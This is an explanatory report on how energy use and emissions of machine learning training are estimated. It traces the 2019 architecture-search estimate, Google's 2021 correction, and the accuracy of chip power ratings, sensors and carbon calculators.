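# The track record of early estimates of machine learning energy use and emissions

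## How an energy or emissions figure is calculated

Machine learning models use electricity at two stages. In training, hundreds or thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to produce a model. In inference, the finished model answers an enormous number of requests, each of which uses little electricity. The chips, called accelerators, are mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They sit in data centres alongside the machines that handle email, video and other online services.

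Developers can find out how much electricity their own machines use, but they have seldom published it, so outside researchers have estimated it from public information such as a model's size or the type of chip. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, drew wide attention to the subject, and many more estimates followed. An estimate is calculated from specifications and assumptions, without metering the actual run or service, while a measured figure is based on metered power or logged machine time. Both now exist for some models, so the early estimates can be checked. Nearly all figures of either kind come from the same short calculation.

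### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). The average US household uses about 10,500 kWh a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Use of energy explained*, or about 29 kWh a day.

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, which would last that household about five weeks. Training runs usually use hundreds or thousands of MWh. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit used for countries and whole industries, is a billion kWh, or a year's supply for about 95,000 such homes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. It projects about 950 TWh for 2030, which the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* notes is slightly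 more than Japan uses today.

### The formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) set out the calculation in two lines in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they had access to its machines.

Energy (kWh) = hours × number of accelerators × average power per accelerator (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (tonnes) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg per kWh) ÷ 1,000

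Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) used the same energy formula, as did Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) for models whose developers had reported no energy figure. The number of accelerators and the hours they run are usually combined as accelerator-hours, so ten chips running for one hour count the same as one chip running for ten.

Average power is the mean power the chip draws over the run. Outsiders rarely know it and often use the rated power instead (also called thermal design power, or TDP), which is the maximum sustained power the chip was designed for. The server's memory, fans, network equipment and ordinary processor also draw power. Patterson and colleagues counted all of these in their power per accelerator. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of models, accounts for them by multiplying rated power by 1.82, because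 an Nvidia server holding eight 700-watt chips can draw 10.2 kilowatts.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling and power conversion add another 10%. Google reports an average of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. The industry average is 1.52 in the survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), or 1.36 if larger sites get more weight. When the data centre is unknown, using an industry average instead of a figure like Google's raises the estimate by 25 to 40%. The Stanford team used 1.1 throughout.

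Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour, measured in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. It varies far more than PUE. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) built an early online calculator, described in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, that estimates emissions from the type of chip, the hours of use and the location. The carbon intensities they used ranged from 20 grams per kWh in Quebec to 820 where all the power came from fossil fuels. They warned of "a large margin of error". Purchases of clean energy can lower the figure further, depending on the accounting rule.

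### Two routes to the accelerator-hours

Energy use is better calculated from a log of the training run. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a conversational model, uses this method. The largest version of the model trained on 1,024 TPUs for 57.7 days, or 1.42 million accelerator-hours. At 289 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.10, that makes 451 MWh. However, the 289 watts was measured on an earlier Google model, Meena, which used the same type of chip.

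Without a log, the hours have to come from the amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Every accelerator has a peak speed in FLOP per second, and no real workload reaches it, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The share of the peak that a workload does achieve is its utilisation. So:

Accelerator-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ 3,600

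Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%. Its staff prefer to calculate total FLOP by counting a model's operations, because this doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Estimating energy still requires that guess, because the FLOP must be converted into hours.

The total FLOP can also introduce errors. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), Le Scao, Wang and colleagues of the open BigScience collaboration, which built the language model BLOOM, pointed out that FLOP are "never directly measured, but always estimated", and that practices differ widely. They separate model FLOP, calculated simply from the model's size and the length of its training text, from hardware FLOP, which also include work that the chips repeat to save memory. Dividing model FLOP by a speed measured in hardware FLOP gives too few hours. Some authors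 count a combined multiply-and-add as one operation and others as two, and a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. For one medical model, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the format and the chip units in use could change the compute figure fourfold.

### GPT-3, worked through

GPT-3 is the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's researchers, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave its training computation as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and their appendix has the derivation. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It trained on 300 billion tokens, a token being the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as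 much again, and that makes six operations in all:

174.6 billion × 300 billion × 6 = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

This leaves out attention, which OpenAI's researchers estimated is typically under 10% of the total. Le Scao and colleagues judged it negligible for BLOOM, a model of almost the same size.

Patterson and colleagues give the rest of the calculation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips and found that each ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP per second during training. The V100's peak is 125 trillion, so utilisation was about 20%.

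1. 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 trillion per second = 12.8 billion chip-seconds, or 3.55 million accelerator-hours
2. 3.55 million hours × 330 watts = 1,170 MWh
3. 1,170 MWh × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh
4. 1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg per kWh = 552 tonnes

The electricity would supply about 120 average US homes for a year. The inputs do not all have the same standing:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
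| Total computation | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | OpenAI, by calculation |
| Speed per chip | 24.6 trillion FLOP per second | OpenAI, by measurement |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 330 W | OpenAI, by measurement |
| PUE | 1.10 | OpenAI, in a private communication |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Inferred from an Nvidia press release |
| Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | Assumed: the US average for 2020 |

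The number of chips does not change the energy estimate, because ten thousand chips would have needed 14.8 days and a thousand would have needed 148, for the same energy. The emissions estimate depends heavily on the carbon intensity of the electricity. GPT-3 ran in a Microsoft data centre, and Microsoft's US regions range from 241 to 737 grams per kWh in Lacoste and colleagues' list. At those intensities, the same 1,287 MWh would give 310 to 950 tonnes.

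The figure of 552 tonnes for GPT-3's emissions is based partly on disclosed data and partly on assumptions. The energy figure of 1,287 MWh is much firmer, but it was also calculated, from measured speed and power, rather than read from a meter. The calculation did not use a log of hours, so it leaves out time the chips lost to crashes and restarts. Checking the earlier outside estimates of GPT-3's energy use against this figure therefore means comparing them with a better-informed calculation.

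### Comparing an estimate with a later figure

The error ratio is the estimate divided by the later measured figure for the same thing, so a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high. Patterson and colleagues ran a small test of two public calculators on models whose emissions they had calculated themselves. The ratios ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 for Lacoste and colleagues' calculator and from 0.91 to 2.42 for Green Algorithms. For both, Patterson and colleagues chose the location closest to the true one, which an outsider often cannot do.

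The ratio is meaningful only if both figures cover the same thing, which means the same activity, within the same measurement boundary, at the same date.

An emissions figure depends heavily on which activities it counts. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final training run, which produced the released model, used 433 MWh and emitted 25 tonnes. It also estimates that this run caused only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing, with the rest coming from trial runs, evaluation and similar work. Comparing a perfect estimate of the final run with the total for the whole project would therefore give an error ratio of 0.37 and wrongly suggest that the estimation method was at fault.

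The measurement boundary is the list of machines and activities that a figure includes. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives 24.7 tonnes for the model's final training run when counting only the power drawn by the computation itself, and 50.5 tonnes when the rest of the operation and the manufacture of the equipment are included. The measured error of other estimates also depends on the boundary. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which filled in missing inputs for many models, estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM based on assumptions about its location and electricity mix. It compared this with a published range of 50 to 80 tonnes, an error ratio between 2.8 and 4.4, but the ratio is 8.9 when the estimate is compared with 24.7 tonnes.

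The same group was reassured by its GPT-4 estimate of 15,000 tonnes, which was close to a reference figure of 12,000 to 15,000. But the reference figure is also an estimate. Epoch AI has only second-hand reports of GPT-4's computation, and gives its own number as an example of its lowest confidence class. If the two estimates draw on the same reports, they could agree closely and both be wrong.

Some figures are not meant to describe the actual training run. Meta's *LLaMA* paper compares models as if all had been trained in one place, so it applies the US average carbon intensity to BLOOM as well. It puts BLOOM's emissions at 27 tonnes on the mostly clean French grid where it was trained, and at about 180 tonnes using the US average. The higher figure is reasonable for ranking models, but it is not an estimate of what BLOOM emitted.

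The date of an estimate matters because hardware and software improve quickly. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a perfect estimate for a chatbot query could appear ten times too high when compared with a measurement made a year later. Training has also become more efficient. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training compute of a Swiss open model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 21 times GPT-3's. Scaling up GPT-3's training energy in proportion gives 25,000 MWh before PUE. The paper's own estimate for the chips is about 5,000 MWh, based on 4,096 GPUs running for 90 days at an assumed 560 watts. Assuming 2020 hardware for this 2025 model would therefore make the estimate about five times too high.

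### Why errors multiply

The formula multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion, and errors in several factors multiply. If an estimator sets the computation, the power, the PUE and the carbon intensity each 1.5 times too high, the result is about 5 times too high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), though no single error would look outrageous.

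The error is largest when every input is off in the same direction, which can easily happen if someone picks the cautious, higher value at each step. If the errors are independent, some cancel. Four inputs multiplied together, each typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, give a result that is typically off by a factor of about 2.25.

An estimate can look good only because the errors in its inputs cancel. Suppose an outsider estimating GPT-3's training energy knew the total FLOP and the type of chip, but none of the other details OpenAI later shared. Assuming 30% utilisation, the low end of Epoch AI's range, gives only two thirds of the true hours. The V100's rated power of 300 watts is 9% below the measured 330, and the US average PUE of 1.59 is 45% too high. Together, these three wrong inputs give about 1,110 MWh, an error ratio of 0.86. Assuming 50% utilisation, which is equally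 defensible, lowers the estimate to about 670 MWh, roughly half the true figure.

Epoch AI gives its entries error bands based on how many inputs its staff had to assume. The band is a factor of 3 either way when every detail is known or nearly known, 10 when some are ambiguous, and 31 when the key inputs are guesses. For training runs, the bands cover only the estimate of computation, not the uncertainty in power, PUE or grid carbon intensity.

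Measurement does not remove all uncertainty from an energy figure. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (Rodriguez, Degioanni and colleagues, 2024) reviews the tools that researchers use to measure or model the energy use of a computing job, from plug-in meters at the wall socket to sensors inside the chip. In earlier comparisons of such tools, one team found that the outputs varied significantly, while another found them relatively similar.

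## The amount of computation in the 2019 architecture search estimate

The best-known overestimate in this field resulted mainly from an error in the amount of computation. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that one neural architecture search project at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent. Strubell was then a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with no access to Google's machines. In 2021, Google's own researchers put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, an error ratio of 88. Most of the error came from a misunderstanding of what the search had trained.

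### How the search worked

A model's architecture is the set of operations it performs on a piece of text, their order, and the width of each. People usually design it by hand. In a neural architecture search, a program generates candidate architectures, trains a model with each, keeps the ones that do well and tries variations of them. Every candidate needs some training, so a search can take far more computation than training one model.

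*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a model design that would translate English into German better. The search began with the Transformer, a 2017 design for machine translation on which most later language models build. There were about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible designs, so the program could only sample them. It kept a population of 100 models. To produce a new one, it drew 30 at random, took the best as a parent and altered each element of the parent's description with a probability of 2.5%. It trained this child, scored it on text kept out of training, then drew another 30 models and deleted the worst of them. Two hundred machines did this in parallel, each with one TPU v2, Google's second-generation machine learning chip.

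A model trains in steps, reading a batch of text and adjusting its parameters once in each. A full run on this task took 300,000 steps, or about 10 hours on one TPU v2, so training all 15,000 candidates at that length would have taken the 200 chips a month. To shorten the search, So and colleagues set hurdles. Each candidate trained briefly, and only those that scored above the average of the current population trained for longer. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 failed the first hurdle. The whole search took 979 million steps, an average of about 65,000 per candidate.

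The search also saved computation by keeping the candidates small. The Transformer has a base size with 65 million parameters and a big size with 213 million. The program trained base-sized models on one chip each, and the team scaled up the winning design afterwards. Patterson and colleagues call this a proxy task, a job that takes less computation and stands in for the real one while the program ranks candidates. But So and colleagues had written that they could find no proxy task that gave an adequate signal, referring to training on a fraction of the data or stopping very early. A reader could easily conclude that the search had used full-sized models throughout.

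### From 979 million steps to 284 tonnes

Strubell and colleagues took the 979 million steps from the search paper. To turn steps into hours they needed a speed, and for that they went to the original Transformer paper, which reports that the big model trained for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips. The rest is the standard formula:

1. 979 million steps × 84 hours ÷ 300,000 steps = 274,120 hours on eight chips
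2. 274,120 hours × 1,515 watts ÷ 1,000 = 415,400 kWh
3. 415,400 kWh × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh
4. 656,347 kWh × 0.954 lb per kWh = 626,155 lb, or 284 tonnes

The 1,515 watts cover eight GPUs plus the server's processor and memory. The PUE of 1.58 was the world average for 2018, and 0.954 pounds per kWh was the US average carbon intensity. The electricity would have supplied about 62 American homes for a year.

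All of these inputs were published or measured, and the arithmetic is right. But the first line wrongly counts every step of the search as a step of the big model on eight chips.

### What Google's researchers changed

Three of the nine people who wrote the 2021 correction, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, had designed the search. Patterson and colleagues made the correction in two stages. They first kept the 2019 paper's assumption of P100 GPUs in an average American data centre and changed only the computing job being estimated.

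The base-sized model trains 2.3 times faster than the big model. Eight P100s take 12 hours to train it for 100,000 steps, or 36 hours for 300,000, against 84 hours for the big model. The search also used a smaller batch. When eight chips train one model together, each chip reads 4,096 tokens per step, which makes a batch of 32,768. In the search, each candidate had one chip and a batch of 4,096, so a step occupied one chip, whereas the 2019 calculation had counted eight. Together the two differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2, without any change of machine.

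The second stage replaced the P100s in the estimate with the TPU v2s that ran the search. The search would have taken about 117,500 hours on P100s but took only 32,633 on TPU v2s. Google measured an average of 208 watts per TPU during the search, including its share of the server's power, compared with 189 watts per P100 in the 2019 paper. The TPUs therefore used 3.3 times less energy for the same work. Google's data centre in Georgia had a PUE of 1.10 at the time.

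| Factor | 2019 estimate | 2021 correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per 300,000 steps on eight P100s | 84 (big model) | 36 (base model) | 2.3 |
| Chips per candidate | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Chip type | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.433 | 0.431 | 1.0 |
| All factors multiplied | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 |

The search used 200 chips for 6.8 days at 208 watts each, which with a PUE of 1.10 comes to 7.5 MWh. The 2019 estimate was 656 MWh. The US average carbon intensity, the last factor in the table, almost exactly matched that of the Georgia grid, so the estimate was 88 times too high for both electricity and emissions. The match is surprising because outsiders usually make their largest errors in carbon intensity.

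The 7.5 MWh figure appears to be only partly measured. Google metered the power, and Patterson and colleagues state that they had exact training times for Google's models. But the 32,633 hours in their appendix is exactly what 979 million steps would take at 10 hours per 300,000 steps. The 10 hours is a rounded figure and the candidates must have differed in speed, so someone seems to have calculated the time from the published step count rather than reading it from a log. An error of 10 or 20% from that source would hardly matter beside a ratio of 88.

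Both figures also leave out some of the computation behind the search paper. To show that their hurdles helped, So and colleagues ran five versions of the search method three times each. Three of the versions gave every candidate a fixed number of steps. Multiplying the reported numbers of models and steps gives about 446 million steps a run for these versions, or 4 billion for the nine runs. At the same speed and power, those runs would have used another 31 MWh, about four times as much as the search that caused the dispute. Adding them would bring the total to about 38 MWh, still only a seventeenth of the 2019 estimate.

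### The TPU hours in the 2019 table

Strubell and colleagues printed the right number of hours, to within ten, so nobody needed Google's help to find it. Their cost table has two rows for the search. One assumes eight P100s and gives 274,120 hours, with energy and emissions. The other assumes one TPU v2 and gives 32,623 hours, ten fewer than the correct product, apparently because of a wrong digit. Energy and emissions are blank in that row because Google had published no figure for the power its chips drew.

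The table's GPU and TPU rows are hard to reconcile. Eight P100s running for 274,120 hours is 2.19 million P100-hours, so the table implies that one TPU v2 did the work of 67 P100s. Patterson and colleagues later found that a TPU v2 was actually 4.3 times as fast as a P100 on the big Transformer. The TPU row was calculated from the base model's speed and the GPU row from the big model's. Both speeds come from runs of 300,000 steps, which may explain why one was used in place of the other.

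The paper's text uses figures from both rows. Its dollar figure for the search, "at least $150k", comes from the TPU row, which gives a range of $44,055 to $146,848. The GPU row gives $942,973 to $3,201,722. The well-known emissions figure could only come from the GPU row.

A rough guess at the missing TPU power would have given a more accurate estimate than substituting different hardware did. If the team had assumed 280 watts, the TPU v2's rated power, with everything else unchanged, the estimate for the search would have been about 14 MWh, an error ratio of 1.9. Even 500 watts per chip, which is far too high, would have given a ratio of 3.4. Leaving a cell blank for lack of data is good practice in itself, but here it meant that the only row with a carbon figure was the P100 row, which described a job Google had never run.

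### Single training runs

The same paper's estimates for ordinary training runs, without a search, are far more accurate. For the big Transformer on eight P100s, Strubell and colleagues calculated 201 kWh and 192 pounds (about 87 kilograms) of CO2 equivalent. Patterson and colleagues repeated the calculation with measured power and got 316 kWh and 136 kilograms for an average American data centre. The original estimates were therefore too low, at 0.64 times the later figures.

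Both estimates use the published 84 hours and nearly the same PUE (1.58 and 1.59). They differ almost entirely in power per chip, which was 189 watts in the 2019 estimate and 296 watts in Google's 2021 estimate, which included everything in the rack. Neither estimate reflects Google's own energy use. In its Iowa data centre, the same run would have used 221 kWh on P100s and only 40 kWh on TPU v2s.

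The low power reading also offset about a third of the overestimate from the other factors in the search estimate. With 296 watts per chip, the 2019 method would have put the search at about 1,025 MWh, and the error ratio would have been 137.

The other single runs in the 2019 table are similarly modest. The base Transformer used 27 kWh, and ELMo, a 2018 language model, used 275. BERT, Google's language model of the same year, used the most energy, at 1,507 kWh on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, with emissions of 1,438 pounds. The rows for training BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 on TPUs are again blank. Strubell and colleagues also used the logs of one of their own research projects to estimate its total emissions, which came to 78,468 pounds. The paper thus included a reasonable estimate for training one typical language model, a few lines above its famous architecture search estimate.

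### "Five cars" and the cost of one model

A table on the first page of the 2019 paper compares its results with everyday emissions. An average American car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds over its lifetime. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", the table lists the big Transformer at 192 pounds and, in the next row, "w/ neural architecture search" at 626,155 pounds, which is 4.97 times the car's total. A reader who misses the words "w/ neural architecture search" would conclude that training one model emits about as much as five cars do over their lifetimes.

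MIT Technology Review (2019) covered the paper that June. Its article opened by saying that training a common large model can emit as much as five cars. Further down, it explained the search and said that BERT had the highest emissions of the models trained without it, at about 1,400 pounds. Other outlets left out the explanation. TechRadar wrote that training a single machine learning algorithm could emit as much as five cars, and in December 2020 an AI researcher writing in The Conversation made the same comparison for "an AI model". MIT News was more careful and gave the figure for "training and searching" a certain architecture, though few outsiders would have known what the searching was.

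The mistake also entered the academic literature. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, counted more than 1,000 papers that cite the 2019 study as a source on machine learning emissions. They name two that mistook the search for a training run and concluded that training the Evolved Transformer, the design the search found, had used over 2 million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Other writers extrapolated from these figures, projecting costs as high as $100 billion for a future model.

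Google's answer is that training the Evolved Transformer emits 2.4 kilograms, takes 120 TPU-hours and costs $40. Dividing 284,019 kilograms by 2.4 gives the gap of about 120,000 that Google's researchers have quoted since. Their lowest figure for one run produces that multiple, and others are possible:

| One training run | Emissions | Five-car figure is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Big Transformer, 2019 estimate | 87 kg | 3,300 times |
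| Big Transformer, P100s, average US data centre, 2021 | 136 kg | 2,100 times |
| Evolved Transformer, TPU v2s in Iowa, local grid mix | 14 kg | 20,000 times |
| Evolved Transformer, TPU v2s in Iowa, after wind power purchases | 2.4 kg | 120,000 times |

Both numbers in the first row come from the 2019 paper, so that row shows the effect of the misquotation alone. Its multiple is the number of steps in the search divided by the number in one training run. The multiple in the last row is about 36 times larger, only because its training run emits that much less. That run emits less because the Evolved Transformer is a more efficient model, Google's chips and data centre use less electricity, and the figure is net of wind power purchases.

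The same caution applies to the ratio between a search and a training run. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, puts the emissions of the search at about 1,300 times those of training the model it found. That compares a search on the Georgia grid in 2018 with a training run in Iowa after deducting wind power. The search used 7.5 MWh of electricity and the training run used 30 kWh, a ratio of 250. That difference is still too large for any figure for a search to be used as a figure for training.

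### Early revisions of the figure

Long before Google published its correction, two other attempts changed the number, and both changed the carbon intensity.

The first was *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt*, an article on the clean energy news site CleanTechnica. It objected that the 2019 paper had used the US average on the grounds that it resembled the energy mix of Amazon's cloud, although none of the models had trained at Amazon and most had trained at Google or Microsoft. The article substituted about 0.033 pounds per kWh, a life-cycle value for wind, solar and hydro power, and got 10 tonnes for the search. That is only three times the later figure of 3.2 tonnes, but it is this close because two errors largely cancel. The estimate keeps all 656 MWh, which is 88 times too much electricity, and uses a carbon intensity 29 times below that of the grid the search really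 used.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum also revised their own estimate in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020), a short version of the 2019 paper for another conference. They halved the carbon intensity to 0.477 pounds per kWh because Amazon now reported 50% renewable energy, and the search's estimated emissions fell to 313,078 pounds, or 142 tonnes. The hours and the 656,347 kWh stayed the same, and the blank cells in the TPU row stayed blank. They kept the PUE at 1.58, although many cloud providers reported less than 1.2, because GPUs give off more heat than ordinary processors.

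The revision reduced the error ratio for emissions to 44 by replacing the one input that had been almost exactly right with a less accurate value. Comparing only the emissions totals would show the improvement but miss the new error.

### Google's interest in the correction

Google had reasons to want the number lowered. By 2020 it was using BERT in its search engine. In December 2020 it parted with Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. VentureBeat wrote that Google had fired Gebru, who called it retaliation. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru's paper cited the 626,155-pound estimate in its section on environmental costs and correctly described it as the emissions from training with a search. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told employees that the paper did not refer to recent research.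 Fortune (2020) pointed out that the technology the paper criticised was a market opportunity for Google.

Google's correction appeared four months later, with Dean as its last author, and VentureBeat reported it as pushback.

Most of the correction does not depend on trusting Google. The factor of 18.7 comes from published speeds for the two model sizes and the search paper's description of one chip per candidate. Google publishes the PUE of its data centres, but nobody outside the company can check the figure of 208 watts per chip. If the chips had drawn their full rated power of 280 watts throughout, the search would have used 10 MWh and the error ratio would have been 65.

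The company's interest is more evident in what its researchers presented alongside the correction, such as the multiple of 120,000 and the argument that the search saved more emissions than it caused. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer design for Meena, a Google chatbot model, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. They add that a search happens once per type of problem and that anyone can reuse the published result. This is a fair point about how to count one-time emissions, but it depends on how often people reuse the design and how many searches produce nothing worth reusing.

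The 2019 authors helped with the correction. Patterson and colleagues thank Strubell for several suggestions on the paper's ideas and organisation, including the advice to add data on five large language models, which is why the paper contains the GPT-3 calculation. They also thank Ganesh and McCallum for comments. They write that the information needed for an accurate estimate was scattered over several subsections of the search paper, and in 2022 they called the faulty estimate understandable.

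Strubell's relations with Dean and Patterson were worse than the acknowledgements suggest. In a later Twitter thread, Strubell accused Dean of raising the old error at every opportunity. Strubell had begun a part-time job at Google in 2020, and described dealings with Dean and Patterson during that time as "quite unnerving". Those dealings contributed to Strubell's decision to leave. Strubell also argued that constant attention to an old estimate distracts from newer and much larger models.

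Strubell accepts that Google's numbers are "technically more correct", but attributes this mainly to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres, and calls the 2019 estimate completely reasonable given what was public. This explanation is only partly right. The carbon intensity made no difference. Google's unpublished power figure did matter, because without it the TPU row had to stay blank. But the largest part of the error, a factor of 18.7, came from treating small models on single chips as big models on eight, even though the 2019 paper itself quotes the line about a base model taking 10 hours on a single TPU.

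The search paper made the mistake easier to make. Its February 2019 version gave the batch size as about 870,000 tokens, more than 200 times the real batch on one chip. The later conference version gives the correct figure of 4,096 tokens per chip. A single line stating the chip-hours and energy used would have prevented the confusion. Patterson and colleagues drew that lesson and urged researchers in their field to publish the energy use of their own large projects.

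## The power drawn by the hardware

Power per chip contributed little to the 88-fold error in the architecture search estimate, because the two papers' figures for it were only 10% apart. It can matter more in other estimates, because outsiders have to rely on someone else's figure. The easiest to find is the rated power that the chip's manufacturer publishes. Calculators and tracking software also supply a figure, and people with access to the machine can read the chip's built-in sensor or attach a meter to the power supply. These methods cover different parts of the machine, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

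### Rated power

A chip seldom runs at its limit for a whole job, so its rated power tends to be too high. The rating also leaves out the rest of the server, so it can be too low for the machine as a whole. Patterson and colleagues published the average power of four chips during training, including each chip's share of the server:

| Chip | Rated power | Average measured power | Error ratio if the rating is used |
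|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 300 W | 271 W | 1.11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 300 W | 325 W | 0.92 |
| Google TPU v2 | 280 W | 221 W | 1.27 |
| Google TPU v3 | 450 W | 283 W | 1.59 |

For the two Nvidia chips, the errors roughly cancel. Nvidia's GPUs adjust their clock speed and voltage as they work, which keeps them close to their rated power. The TPU v2 and v3 lack this feature, so their average draw is much further below the rating. Their draw also varies with the job. A TPU v3 averaged 310 watts while training T5 and 245 watts while training Switch Transformer, both Google language models. Its rated power of 450 watts is 1.45 times its average for T5 and 1.84 times its average for Switch Transformer.

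Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82, a factor based on the maximum draw of a whole server of a newer type. For the V100s that trained GPT-3, this method would give 546 watts per chip, 1.65 times the 330 watts that OpenAI measured.

A chip's rated power is least reliable as an estimate of its actual use when a powerful chip has little to do. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained small image classifiers on an Nvidia H100 that could draw up to 800 watts. The chip drew between 146 and 305 watts, so the maximum was 2.6 to 5.5 times too high. But 800 watts was too low for the whole server, which held four such chips, only one of them training. Even when the server was idle, a calibrated meter measured 783 watts more than the sensors for the processors, memory and GPU reported.

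### The chip's own sensor

Most recent Nvidia GPUs measure their own power. Current flows through a small resistor on the circuit board, and the voltage across it shows how much current the card is drawing. Researchers usually read the result with nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with the driver.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this sensor on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched the chip between high and low power at fixed intervals and compared the sensor's readings with that pattern. For the cards in their own lab, they also placed a separate meter, which took 5,000 readings a second, between the power supply and the GPU.

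At a steady load the sensor was usually within 5% of the meter. Nvidia's documentation gives the margin as 5 watts, but the error grows with the power drawn, so on a 700-watt chip it can reach 35 watts. Each card has its own error, caused mostly by small differences between resistors, and much of it may average out over thousands of cards.

Timing causes larger errors. On the A100, the chip's reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only the last 25, so three quarters of the running time goes unmeasured. On the V100 and P100, the reading covers 10 milliseconds out of every 20. The H100 has the same gap as the A100 in its "instant" reading, while its default reading is an average over one second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor, the "instant" GPU reading also includes the processor's power.

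The effect is serious for short jobs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary workloads once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. They then repeated each job for at least five seconds, inserted short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of it, and discarded the readings from the warm-up. This reduced the average error to 5%, about the error of the sensor itself.

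A long training run already provides this repetition, because the chip performs nearly the same step thousands of times. On the H100, Kocher and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.64 between nvidia-smi and the external meter for single passes through the training data, which lasted about 12 seconds each. For complete training runs the correlation was 0.99, although nvidia-smi still read lower than the meter, typically by about 12%. The correlation for single passes was low because nvidia-smi, a command-line program, sometimes returned ten readings or fewer when the researchers had expected over a hundred. When they read the sensor through Nvidia's software library, NVML, the correlation for single passes was also 0.99.

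Other tests on recent cards gave similar results. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source meter, reports that Nvidia's energy reading on an RTX 4000 Ada matched the meter reasonably well but missed the brief dips between phases of a job. The reading on an AMD W7700 matched closely. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) avoids the one-second average by reading the chip's running total of energy use at the start and end of a task and taking the difference.

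*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared the power sensors of two Nvidia cards with a meter on the whole machine. The readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a constant gap for the power drawn by the rest of the computer. The sensors are accurate enough for most purposes, but they measure only the GPU.

### Calculators and tracking software

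Lacoste and colleagues' online calculator multiplies the hours of use by a fixed power for each type of chip. CodeCarbon, which some of the same people developed, runs alongside a job and repeatedly reads the GPU's sensor and a similar counter in Intel processors. When it has no readings, it uses half the chip's rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education.

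Patterson and colleagues tested two calculators that use fixed power figures, with mixed results. The geometric mean of the error ratios was 0.92 for Lacoste and colleagues' calculator and 1.48 for Green Algorithms. These ratios compare emissions, so they include errors in carbon intensity as well as power. Lacoste and colleagues' calculator has since adopted Google's measured averages for the TPU v2 and v3. This should make it more accurate for those chips, but its results are no longer an independent check on Google's.

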